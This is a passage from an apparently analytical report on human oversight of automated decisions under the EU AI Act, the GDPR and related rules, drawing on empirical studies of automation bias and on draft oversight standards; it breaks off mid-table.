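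The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" can mislead on their own. Wilson and colleagues point out that the loop metaphor fits robots, whose sensors send information to a controller that sends instructions back to the motors. A person can become part of that loop. A system that refuses a loan has no such return path, so the metaphor explains little about what the person does. Asking what the default is avoids the metaphor but leaves out other things that matter, such as whether the person sees the machine's suggestion before forming an opinion.

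### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux turned a similar test into definitions. They call a human in the loop constitutive, because the process cannot reach a decision without that person. A human on the loop is corrective, because the process would reach a decision anyway and the person can only change it. In slightly simpler words, their definitions are:

- **Human in the loop.** Without this person's contribution, the process cannot produce an effective decision in any of the ways it might run.
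- **Human on the loop.** By default, the process produces a decision without this person, who can still intervene to prevent, change or override the decision, or to change the process itself.
- **Human overseer.** This person is systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and is in a position to do so, in order to reduce its risks substantially.

A person in the loop has been compared to a gate, because nothing happens until they approve it, and a person on the loop to a switch, because the system acts unless they stop it. The two can look almost the same on a screen, and a well-known scale of automation levels puts them next to each other. But they can have different results when nobody is at work. If a benefits office closes on Friday evening with 50 refusals pending, all 50 wait until Monday if a clerk has to approve them, but go out on Saturday if the clerk has 24 hours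 to veto them.

The definitions depend on what would have happened without the person. If a system makes 100 decisions and an overseer changes five, the overseer was necessary only for those five outcomes. Reviewing the other 95 can still be useful, since an attentive overseer would have stopped a faulty decision. A clerk who has to sign every decision is necessary for all 100, and is therefore always in the loop, however routine signing has become.

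On-the-loop control can happen at different times. An overseer may watch the system and step in before an output takes effect, review its records every week and adjust it for the future, or set limits in advance and revise them later. Many reviews under the GDPR don't quite match any of these, because they correct a single decision after it has caused harm. For example, a clerk may restore a person's benefit three weeks after it stopped, which is too late to prevent the harm but still changes that person's case.

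Baum and Laux also distinguish people who form their own judgement alongside the machine from people who form it through the machine. A judge who reads a risk score can still weigh the rest of the file independently, while a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display could not reach the same judgement without it. People on the loop can also become dependent in this way. A doctor who has worked with an early-warning system for years may come to recognise danger by the same signs the system uses, and so miss the cases it fails to flag.

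### How Article 14 fits

On this account, human oversight in the AI Act's sense is a demanding form of on-the-loop control. Someone who clicks "approve" on every file without thinking is in the loop but does not oversee the system. One person can be in the loop and also oversee the system, but they would then be checking a process they are part of. Baum and Laux suggest having someone else review the overall pattern of decisions.

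Their account fits most of Article 14 but not its fifth paragraph, which requires two people to confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it. This requirement is a gate, and the preamble to the AI Act calls it an "enhanced human oversight requirement". The article's warning about automation bias also applies particularly to systems that advise human decision-makers, who are often in the loop. Baum and Laux offer their taxonomy as a general proposal, not as an interpretation of the Act's own terms. Applied to Article 14, it suggests that the article requires at least a working switch and permits a gate, which is mandatory only for remote biometric identification.

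### One benefits system, three arrangements

Suppose a national agency uses an AI system to find people who no longer qualify for housing benefit. The system is high-risk under Annex III because it evaluates eligibility for a public benefit, so Article 14 will apply to it from December 2027. The GDPR already applies to it.

**A clerk approves each decision.** The agency keeps paying a benefit until a clerk approves stopping it. If all the clerks are ill, everyone keeps their benefit, even people no longer entitled to it. This arrangement satisfies Article 22 of the GDPR if the clerks really examine the cases and can disagree with the system. If they confirm everything, the decisions still count as solely automated. To satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act as well, the system must let someone understand its weaknesses, disregard its recommendations and stop it.

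Suppose a benefits agency's system stops payments automatically, even when no clerk is at work, and a clerk can restore them later. This can satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not generally require a person to look at a case before the output takes effect. But oversight has to match the risk, and a court might find that a clerk should have a few days to object before someone loses their rent money. Under the GDPR, the agency would need an EU or national law that authorises the automated decisions and provides safeguards, because it has no contract with the claimants and their consent would hardly be free if they could lose the benefit by refusing.

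**A manager decides whether to use the system.** The manager sees monthly totals and can switch the system off, but nobody can restore a single person's payment. This probably wouldn't satisfy Article 14, because an overseer should be able to override the system's output in a particular case. Even a law authorising the automated decisions would probably have to give claimants some individual remedy to satisfy the GDPR. The agency still needs the manager, because Article 26 will require the agency to suspend a system that endangers people's rights, and a clerk usually can't suspend one.

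If a delivery platform used the same arrangements to suspend couriers, only the clerk's approval could satisfy the Platform Work Directive.

The agency could also combine all three. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends choosing the mode based on what is at stake. Managers, whom it describes as "over the loop", would approve the system and review its overall results. Other staff would monitor the system, and a person would decide individual cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable people.

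A gate, which stops a decision from taking effect until a clerk acts, protects someone who already receives a benefit, because the payments continue in the meantime. A new applicant gets no money while waiting, and might prefer a system that pays immediately and lets the clerk check later. An agency could therefore automate approvals and require a clerk for every refusal. It might still need a legal basis for the automatic approvals, but few recipients would object to them.

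### The rules side by side

The table shows the default under each rule. "On the loop" means that the rule does not require a person to act first, although a company may choose to require it.

| Rule | Mode implied | When the human acts | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | On the loop | While the system is in use | The output can take effect |
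| AI Act, two-person rule (from December 2027) | In the loop | Before anyone acts on a biometric match | Nobody may act on the match |
| GDPR, Article 22: general rule | In the loop | Before a significant decision | There is no valid decision |
| GDPR, Article 22: contract or consent exception | On the loop | Afterwards, if the person affected asks | The decision stands |
| Platform Work Directive: suspension, termination and similar harm | In the loop | Before the decision | The worker keeps the account |
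| Platform Work Directive: other automated decisions | On the loop | During general oversight, or when a worker requests a review | The decision stands |
| Machinery Regulation (from January 2027) | On the loop, where a supervisor is relevant | Usually after an alert | The machine keeps working and performs its own safety functions |
| Driverless vehicles: while driving | On the loop, if there is an operator | When a stop seems necessary | The car keeps driving |
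| Driverless vehicles: at a standstill | In the loop, if the car needs the operator's confirmation | Before the car moves | The car stays where it is |

Several laws appear twice because the human's role differs from one decision to another. A remote operator can be a switch while a taxi is moving, able to stop it, and a gate once it has stopped and needs approval for a manoeuvre it has proposed. Under the European Commission's approval rules, the car's own checks may be enough to let it continue after a safety stop, so the operator is a gate then only if the manufacturer designs the car to wait for the operator's approval.

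The European Union's Platform Work Directive treats decisions differently depending on how serious they are. A platform that refuses to pay for a job must give written reasons, but the directive does not list such refusals among the decisions that a human must take. A courier who is refused €6 for a delivery can therefore probably have the decision reviewed afterwards, but probably cannot insist that a human make it in the first place.

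The Machinery Regulation has something like a gate, since a machine cannot operate while its supervisory function is inactive. However, this depends on the device rather than the supervisor's attention, so a weeding robot keeps working if the farmer falls asleep with the app running.

The proposed reform of Article 22 of the GDPR would make the contract exception easier to use. Some decisions that now require human involvement before they are made would instead be reviewed by a human only if the person affected requests it.

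### Can a switch protect people better than a gate?

Baum and Laux argue that well-implemented oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the human in the loop that Article 22's wording seems to require. That wording concerns whether a person took part in the decision, which they can do without thinking. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites Wagner and colleagues' finding that people often "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to assess it. People may also try to reduce their own responsibility by following the computer's advice.

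Suppose, for example, that the benefits agency's system proposes to stop 1,000 payments a week and is wrong about 100 of them, and that the agency has about 33 hours of staff time. The figures below are assumptions.

- If clerks have to approve every case, they have two minutes for each. Suppose they catch ten of the 100 errors.
- If overseers examine 200 cases for ten minutes each, suppose they catch 80% of the errors they see. A random selection would contain about 20 errors, so they would catch 16.
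- If they select cases where the system is known to be weak, such as claimants with irregular incomes, the 200 cases might contain 60 errors. They would then catch 48.

Switching to overseers who examine a random sample works better here because staff can concentrate on fewer cases. Overseers may also notice a repeated error, such as the system treating one-off payments as regular income, and correct it for everyone. But if the clerks could catch 30 errors at two minutes per case, they would do better than the overseers.

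The on-the-loop arrangement also has drawbacks. Nobody looks at the other 800 cases, and payments may stop before an overseer restores them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that people who review only overall results notice harm to individuals late. Baum and Laux add that monitoring can be harder than deciding, because overseers must stay alert to a process they take no part in.

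The comparison is also uneven because it sets a careful switch against a careless gate. If clerks at the gate spent ten minutes on every case and caught 80% of the errors, they would find 80 errors, but the work would take 167 hours. A careless switch could be the worst arrangement, because payments would stop without anyone opening the file.

Regulators and the Amsterdam court have read Article 22 more strictly than its wording suggests, requiring human involvement to be meaningful. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight, so Article 14 does not guarantee a careful overseer. Article 22 also gives claimants a right they can invoke, which Article 14 does not. Baum and Laux are probably right that an effective power to intervene is better than nominal human approval, but this is a reason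 to make both effective rather than to prefer the power to intervene in general.

### The right to be judged by a person

Some people believe that a person should make certain decisions even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. European law reflected this idea long before modern AI. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* traces it to a French law of 1978, which banned relying solely on automated profiling in certain decisions about human conduct. The EU later adopted a version of the rule in its Data Protection Directive and then in Article 22 of the GDPR.

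*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) makes the strongest form of the case, arguing that some decisions by a machine would be unjust even if human experts agreed with the result. It holds that when someone's fundamental interests are at stake, especially life or liberty, respect for their dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision. On this view, if an agency's software denies a prisoner parole and a panel later finds the decision correct, the agency has still wronged the prisoner, because nobody took responsibility for keeping them in prison.

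Better monitoring would not answer this objection, because by Baum and Laux's own analysis, an overseer who watches a decision without intervening has no causal effect on it. The overseer may be responsible for failing to intervene, but did not make the decision.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that decisions based on general patterns can harm people who do not fit them, and bases a right to be an exception on dignity. This right does not entitle anyone to a favourable result. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) notes that fully automated decisions usually consider no further information about the person and their situation. A clerk, by contrast, could phone a claimant whose income rose for one month and learn that they had sold their late mother's car.

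People who face such decisions may notice the difference. In the laboratory study *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), many participants initially found algorithmic decisions undignified or strange as they thought aloud about different scenarios. One complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". The study shows how people react to the idea of automated decisions, but not whether they would give up accuracy to have a person decide.

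The argument from dignity supports having a person actually make the decision, with enough time to do so. It does not support a nominal approval step, since a clerk who confirms a case without reading it has not really decided it. The argument's strength depends on what is at stake. It is strong for prison or deportation and weak for a €10 phone contract. Housing benefit is somewhere in between, and a claimant facing eviction might reasonably care more about an accurate decision than about who makes it.

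EU law does not consistently reserve its strictest human-approval requirements for the decisions where this argument is strongest. A platform must have a human decide whether to suspend a courier's account. But EU or national law can exempt police, migration and asylum authorities from the two-person check on biometric matches, even though their decisions can deprive people of their liberty.

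## Do human overseers catch the system's errors?

In the benefits office example, which arrangement was better depended on how many errors people caught, and those figures were assumptions. Researchers have measured actual rates, mostly in experiments with professionals. Reviewers often miss more than half of a system's errors and change some correct outputs.

### Recruiters and lenders

The experiment most relevant to the AI Act came from the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much borrowed money to pay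 back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

One group chose without help. A second group received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. A third group received advice from a "generic" system that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of system they had, and warned the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

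The professionals followed the discriminatory generic system as often as the fair one. Even when a system graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. The advice still changed the results. Without a system, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians.

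Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair system partly to favour the kinds of applicants they already preferred. A reviewer who often overrides a system is therefore not necessarily correcting its errors. The Commission's researchers wrote in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

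The conditions of the experiment partly explain this. Nobody had assigned the professionals to look for discrimination, and their pay rewarded performance. The generic models were also more accurate on the data used to develop them (over 91%, against 84.5% for the fair ones), so a professional who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow the discriminatory advice. A bank that pays loan officers according to repayment rates could create the same conflict. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

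### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medical researchers have studied the opposite problem, too much trust, for longer. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They were given suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

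| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of these mammograms correctly. The size of the drop is a poor guide to hospital practice because no real patient was at risk and 30% of the suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use.

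A system can also mislead people by not flagging anything. In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked without it, and 39% when they used it. This study was small too, and its 60 test cases contained an unusually high number of errors.

Not every mistake made with AI is due to automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study in which 40 clinicians used AI to diagnose knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of their errors with AI assistance. People may defer just as much to a colleague. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

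### Checking what a language model writes

Recent studies have moved from image analysis to large language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, tested 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training each. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the physicians whose recommendations had no planted errors.

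The training covered how to evaluate AI output critically and was far longer than the short online course that might satisfy the AI Act's literacy duty, but it still did not prevent the drop. It may have made the drop smaller, though the trial had no untrained group to test this.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in Europe of CORA, a system that answers questions about skin diseases and cites medical sources. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions without help. After each one, they saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 correct ones with wrong ones.

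The citations made physicians more willing to accept CORA's answers, including the wrong ones. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain some of the difference.

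People may also notice an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts checked scores that a language model had given to teaching videos, including 26 scores that the researchers had falsified. The experts disagreed with 44% of the false scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. They had also rated the videos themselves before seeing the model's scores. They rarely revised those ratings, and did so almost as often when the model was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). An expert who had already given a good rating did not need to change it, so the low revision rate is only partly a failure. But in an office where the machine's output takes effect by default, an error would stand if the overseer disagreed and did not act.

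### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer improves the results only by fixing more errors than they introduce. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer fixes 15 of the errors (30%) but also changes 19 of the 950 correct outputs (2%) to wrong ones. The total is then 54 errors, four more than without a review.

The general formula uses three rates. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The share of wrong results after review is:

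e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

Review reduces the number of errors if this is less than *e*, which simplifies to:

c × e > s × (1 − e), or c ÷ s > (1 − e) ÷ e

At an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side of the last expression is 95 ÷ 5 = 19, so the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. The reviewer in the example is only 15 times as likely. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

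The next table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the quality of the system:

| System errors in 1,000 cases | Fixed | Added | Errors after review | Highest spoiling rate at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 | 7.5% |
| 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 3 | 20 | 27 | 0.3% |

This reviewer is useful only while the system's error rate is above 6.25%. Below that rate, the same reviewer introduces more errors than they fix, because a more accurate system leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs that the reviewer can wrongly change.

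In practice, the reviewer's own rates would probably change as well. People may stop looking carefully when errors are rare, which lowers *c*, but they may also interfere less, which lowers *s*. A reviewer who never changes anything is of no use, even though they add no errors.

The CORA study provides counts for the formula. They imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 cases (12.5%). The physicians' final answers were right in 31 of those 92 cases (about 34%). They were wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right (about 10%), mostly because the physicians kept their own mistaken answers. In total, 128 final answers were wrong, 36 more than if the physicians had accepted everything CORA suggested. At these rates, their review would have reduced errors only if CORA had been wrong in more than about 24% of cases.

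The physicians were much more accurate with CORA than without it, but less accurate than CORA working alone. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and a real patient can tell a doctor things that CORA never receives.

The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful, though they often are not. In the first example, the reviewer fixed 15 errors and added 19, so the review would still be worthwhile if each fixed error would have done at least 1.3 times as much harm as each added one. A benefits agency could reasonably accept that trade, because wrongly stopping a family's rent money can do much more harm than paying someone for a month too long.

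The results of a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues fit this arithmetic. It combined over a hundred studies and, as Wilson and colleagues report, found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Adding people made the results worse when the AI was better than the people, but the combination did better than either alone when the people were better. A combination can do worse than the better of the two and still do better than people without AI.

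Later trials have mostly had similar results. In a 2024 trial described by Sánchez, 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians in two newer trials benefited from AI, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that physicians with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in either trial. One of these, from 2026, compared using AI for a first opinion with using it for a second. GPT-4 is now an old model, and more accurate ones leave a reviewer even less room to improve the results, unless the reviewer has information the model lacks.

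### Losing the skill to disagree

An overseer can correct a system only if they can recognise the right answer themselves. People who stop practising may lose this ability, which would lower *c* over time.

The best direct evidence comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues studied four endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Their study, which Sánchez appraises, compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before its introduction and the rest in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

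If overseers' ability to correct errors declined by the same proportion, about a fifth, the reviewer in the example above would fix 12 errors instead of 15, and 57 would remain. But the Polish study compared two periods without assigning doctors to groups at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. It also covered only three months of AI use, so it is hard to say whether the loss lasts. Sánchez searched four databases in the summer of 2026 and found no other study that measured doctors' unaided performance after routine use of AI. The loss of skill is plausible but not well established, and nobody seems to have tested it in caseworkers or loan officers.

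### How often officials depart from the system

Outside laboratories, most of the data concern how often officials override a system. In 2014, Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that 2% were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile were less likely to get help from the job centre, and single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be in it. Clerks could change a profile, but the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

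AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes an official evaluation in which 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. Many clerks may have disagreed with the software but left the profile alone because changing it was too much trouble, not because they trusted the software too much.

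Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. It scores each prisoner on 43 risk factors, and its conclusions go into the report a judge receives when the prisoner applies for parole. According to an audit cited by Euronews (2024), it had affected the cases of about 7,713 people as of 2022. Staff can depart from its result, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their assessment seems to match it in the great majority of cases. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, also thinks people mostly accept the tool's evaluation by default.

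Spanish police use another system, VioGén, to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. A 2022 audit by Eticas reported that officers kept the automatically assigned risk level in about 95% of cases.

*El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of the two Spanish systems, argues that both show automation bias and concludes that the AI Act's oversight requirement is ineffective in practice. That conclusion is premature, because the requirement does not apply until December 2027 and the study relies on legal sources and documents rather than tests of officials' decisions. Automation bias is quite possible, but a low override rate alone does not prove it, since careful officials who use an accurate system will also rarely override it. The researcher Castillo Ocaranza finds the Catalan tool about as accurate as human experts and more lenient.

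An example shows how little the rate reveals. Suppose three offices each handle 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and each overrides 20 of them:

- In the first office, the system makes 20 errors and staff correct all of them. No errors remain.
- In the second, the system makes 50 errors and staff correct 20. Thirty remain.
- In the third, the system also makes 50 errors, but staff change 20 correct decisions. Seventy errors remain.

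All three have an override rate of 2%. Telling them apart would require finding the right answer in a sample of cases, including cases where the staff agreed with the system. A high override rate is no better evidence, because the recruiters and lenders in the Commission's experiment often rejected advice for bad reasons.

The right answer can be hard to find. If a prisoner stays in prison because of a high risk score, nobody learns whether they would have reoffended after release. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may not even agree on what is fair.

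### The Swedish mammography trial

Careful use of AI with human reviewers can also work well. In Sweden, standard practice is for two radiologists to read each screening mammogram. A trial called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. The final results, published in January 2026 and summarised by Sánchez, favoured the AI-supported group:

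| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do. The difference in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, but it suggests that the new arrangement did not miss more cancers. The trial did not measure deaths or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm.

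The main difference from the earlier experiments was that the AI's risk scores guided how many radiologists read each examination. In general, one radiologist read the lower-risk examinations and two read those with the highest risk of cancer. In the experiment with 27 radiologists, the supposed AI rated every image and the radiologists had to decide whether to believe the rating.

The task also made checking easier, because the software marked suspicious areas that a radiologist could examine directly in the image. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI helps more with finding things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, where checking a conclusion takes almost as much work as reaching it. This explanation is plausible but untested. Checking a fraud score is probably closer to open-ended diagnosis, because no part of the file shows a caseworker directly whether the claimant is honest.

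The real software was presumably also wrong much less often than the simulated advice in the laboratory. The radiologists were trained specialists whose job was to find cancer, which was also the purpose of the oversight. The recruiters and lenders, by contrast, had a financial reason to care more about performance than about discrimination.

The trial shows that radiologists with AI can do better than two radiologists without it. But it did not include a group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it does not show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, or whether AI alone would have done worse or just as well. The comparison with current practice is more useful to a health service deciding whether to replace double reading, but a legislator deciding whether to require human review would learn more from a comparison with AI alone.

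### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, the American researcher whose argument about accountability came up earlier, draws a more radical conclusion from evidence of this kind. In a 2022 article in *Computer Law & Security Review*, he argues that policies on government algorithms rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively, as quoted by Wilson and colleagues. His argument has three steps:

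1. People generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. They miss errors, and they introduce new errors and biases of their own.
2. The policies still make it look as if someone has dealt with the risk. An agency can therefore adopt a flawed algorithm that it would have found hard to defend without a human reviewer.
3. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency can blame the reviewer.

Requiring oversight could then do harm by making it more acceptable to use bad systems. Green instead proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

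One reply to Green is that the first step of his argument is too general. The Swedish radiologists did well with AI, and The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts in the United Kingdom who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. But the same article reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The article concludes that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. Walter (2023) similarly argues that people should monitor AI only in uses where there is proof that they prevent harm. These writers reject Green's generalisation but agree with him that human oversight must be shown to work.

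*Keeping an Eye on AI* accepts that oversight fails easily and that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, but treats this as a design problem. A person who checks individual outputs should be only one layer of oversight. Others should monitor results across many cases and change the system if necessary, and compliance staff should enforce the rules. This reply is convincing for repeated errors, but less so for unusual ones in a single file. It also moves towards Green's position, since it shifts much of the work from the individual reviewer to the institution.

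Green criticises policies that use a human reviewer to make an algorithm acceptable. A third reply is that under the AI Act, as the Commission reads it, adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class or excuse it from the other requirements. Green's objection applies more strongly to Article 22 of the GDPR, which does not cover a decision if a person plays a meaningful part in it.

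The second and third steps of Green's argument are harder to test, because nobody can observe which algorithms agencies would have rejected without a human reviewer. The Polish case fits his account fairly well. The clerks' power to change a profile did little to correct a system that many job centres considered useless. Poland's human rights commissioner took the system to the Constitutional Court, and the government then decided to scrap it. The main objection in court was that the law itself should have specified what data the system used, so the case did not establish how often the profiles were wrong.

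The AI Act only partly provides the institutional check that Green wants. A public agency will have to describe its oversight arrangements in the fundamental rights impact assessment, but it will not have to include evidence that its caseworkers can catch the system's errors.

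## How can oversight be designed and tested?

Article 14 gives providers little help in judging whether people can oversee their systems effectively. It sets no detection rate or response time, and it requires a minimum number of people only for checking remote biometric matches. European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard on human oversight. Spain's AI agency and several research groups have published advice on designing and testing oversight.

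### The draft European standard

The draft, prEN 18229-3, comes from JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Germany's national standards body, DIN, has made the table of contents public in its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the full text is for sale. DIN describes the 29-page draft as aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service in any sector, so it would have to work for both credit scores and surgical robots.

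Part 3 now deals with human oversight, but some older guidance refers to Part 1, where the standards bodies originally planned to cover oversight, logging and transparency together. The version of Part 1 that went out for comment in May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging.

Part 3 sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the ordinary sense of these terms, a loan officer reviews retrospectively by checking last week's refusals, intervenes on an alert by stepping in when the software reports a jump in refusals, and monitors continuously by watching refusals as they come in.

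None of the three families covers prior human approval, the first form of oversight listed in the Commission's 2020 White Paper. The draft mentions something like it only for remote biometric identification, where one clause deals with technical ways to prevent "unreviewed identification outputs". This fits the reading that Article 14 generally puts people on the loop.

The draft also links oversight to risk management, with clauses on identifying risk scenarios, the reaction timeframe, overloaded overseers, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The reaction timeframe limits the choice of measures. A weekly review can correct a wrong credit limit but cannot stop a robot arm that is about to hit someone.

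Another group of clauses covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including "limitations on residual risk". The wording of this clause could matter a lot to a bank that buys a credit-scoring system, because the bank has to carry out those measures.

There are separate clauses for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state. This helps engineers because each function can fail separately. For example, an override may work while a reversal fails. Other clauses cover making overseers aware of automation bias and testing for it.

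Following the standard will give providers a presumption of compliance only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Germany's public enquiry on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. No result appears to have come out by early December, and the Commission has not cited the draft. The only AI Act standard it has cited, in October, covers quality management, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports.

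### How the Commission will judge the standard

The European Commission will check the finished standard against a list of criteria that it described to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. Under these criteria, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources.

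This last criterion is hard to apply to human oversight. A provider can show that its screen displays a warning, but whether a loan officer reads it depends on training, workload and the bank's targets. The standard may therefore be more precise about screens and buttons than about working conditions, although the draft does have a clause on the competence of people who review biometric matches.

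The Commission reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed their technical requirements were. If the final standards are inadequate, it can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the AI Act. As of February 2026, it had no plans to do so but was considering guidance to cover the delay.

A provider might also consult the international draft ISO/IEC 42105, listed in DIN's *Information technology* (2025), for guidance on human oversight. Following it would not by itself give a presumption of compliance. The Commission has already rejected an international standard on AI management as a substitute for the European one on quality management, partly because the two use "risk" in different senses.

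### What Spain's agency asks for

AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, gives providers and deployers separate tasks in its non-binding guide. The deployer works out what the AI Act requires of the process the system will support, and tests whether the system meets those requirements before accepting it. The deployer also decides how much autonomy the system should have. The provider builds the technical means for that choice and an interface for monitoring the system.

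Both also need a governance model that includes a team of managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors, regular risk assessments, and training that ends with a check on what people have learned. In a hospital, the model should put special emphasis on new versions of the system, for instance when the provider adds data on other illnesses.

AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, because harm to someone's rights can be difficult to reverse. This is stricter than Article 14. In one of the guide's two examples, an official validates each amount of social aid that a system proposes. That seems reasonable, since a family can usually wait a day for an accurate decision. In the other example, a doctor validates each dose that a smart insulin pump proposes, which would be impractical for pumps that adjust the dose every few minutes.

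The guide lists 32 documents that could help to show compliance. It assigns 20 to the provider, 11 to the deployer and one to both. They include manuals for the interface, a description of the system's level of autonomy and instructions for interrupting it. None is specifically a report on how many errors the overseers caught. However, AESIA wants deployers to analyse how staff respond to deliberate errors during training, and a bank could include the results as an additional document.

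### Conditions for effective oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* offers a more systematic way to find weaknesses. It treats monitoring as signal detection, in which an overseer collects clues until they justify stepping in. Three of its conditions concern monitoring and two concern intervention. The table gives hypothetical examples of how each condition could fail for the loan officer who reviews the self-employed translator's application.

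| Condition | Question | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Does the officer have the right information? | The file omits the translator's short credit history |
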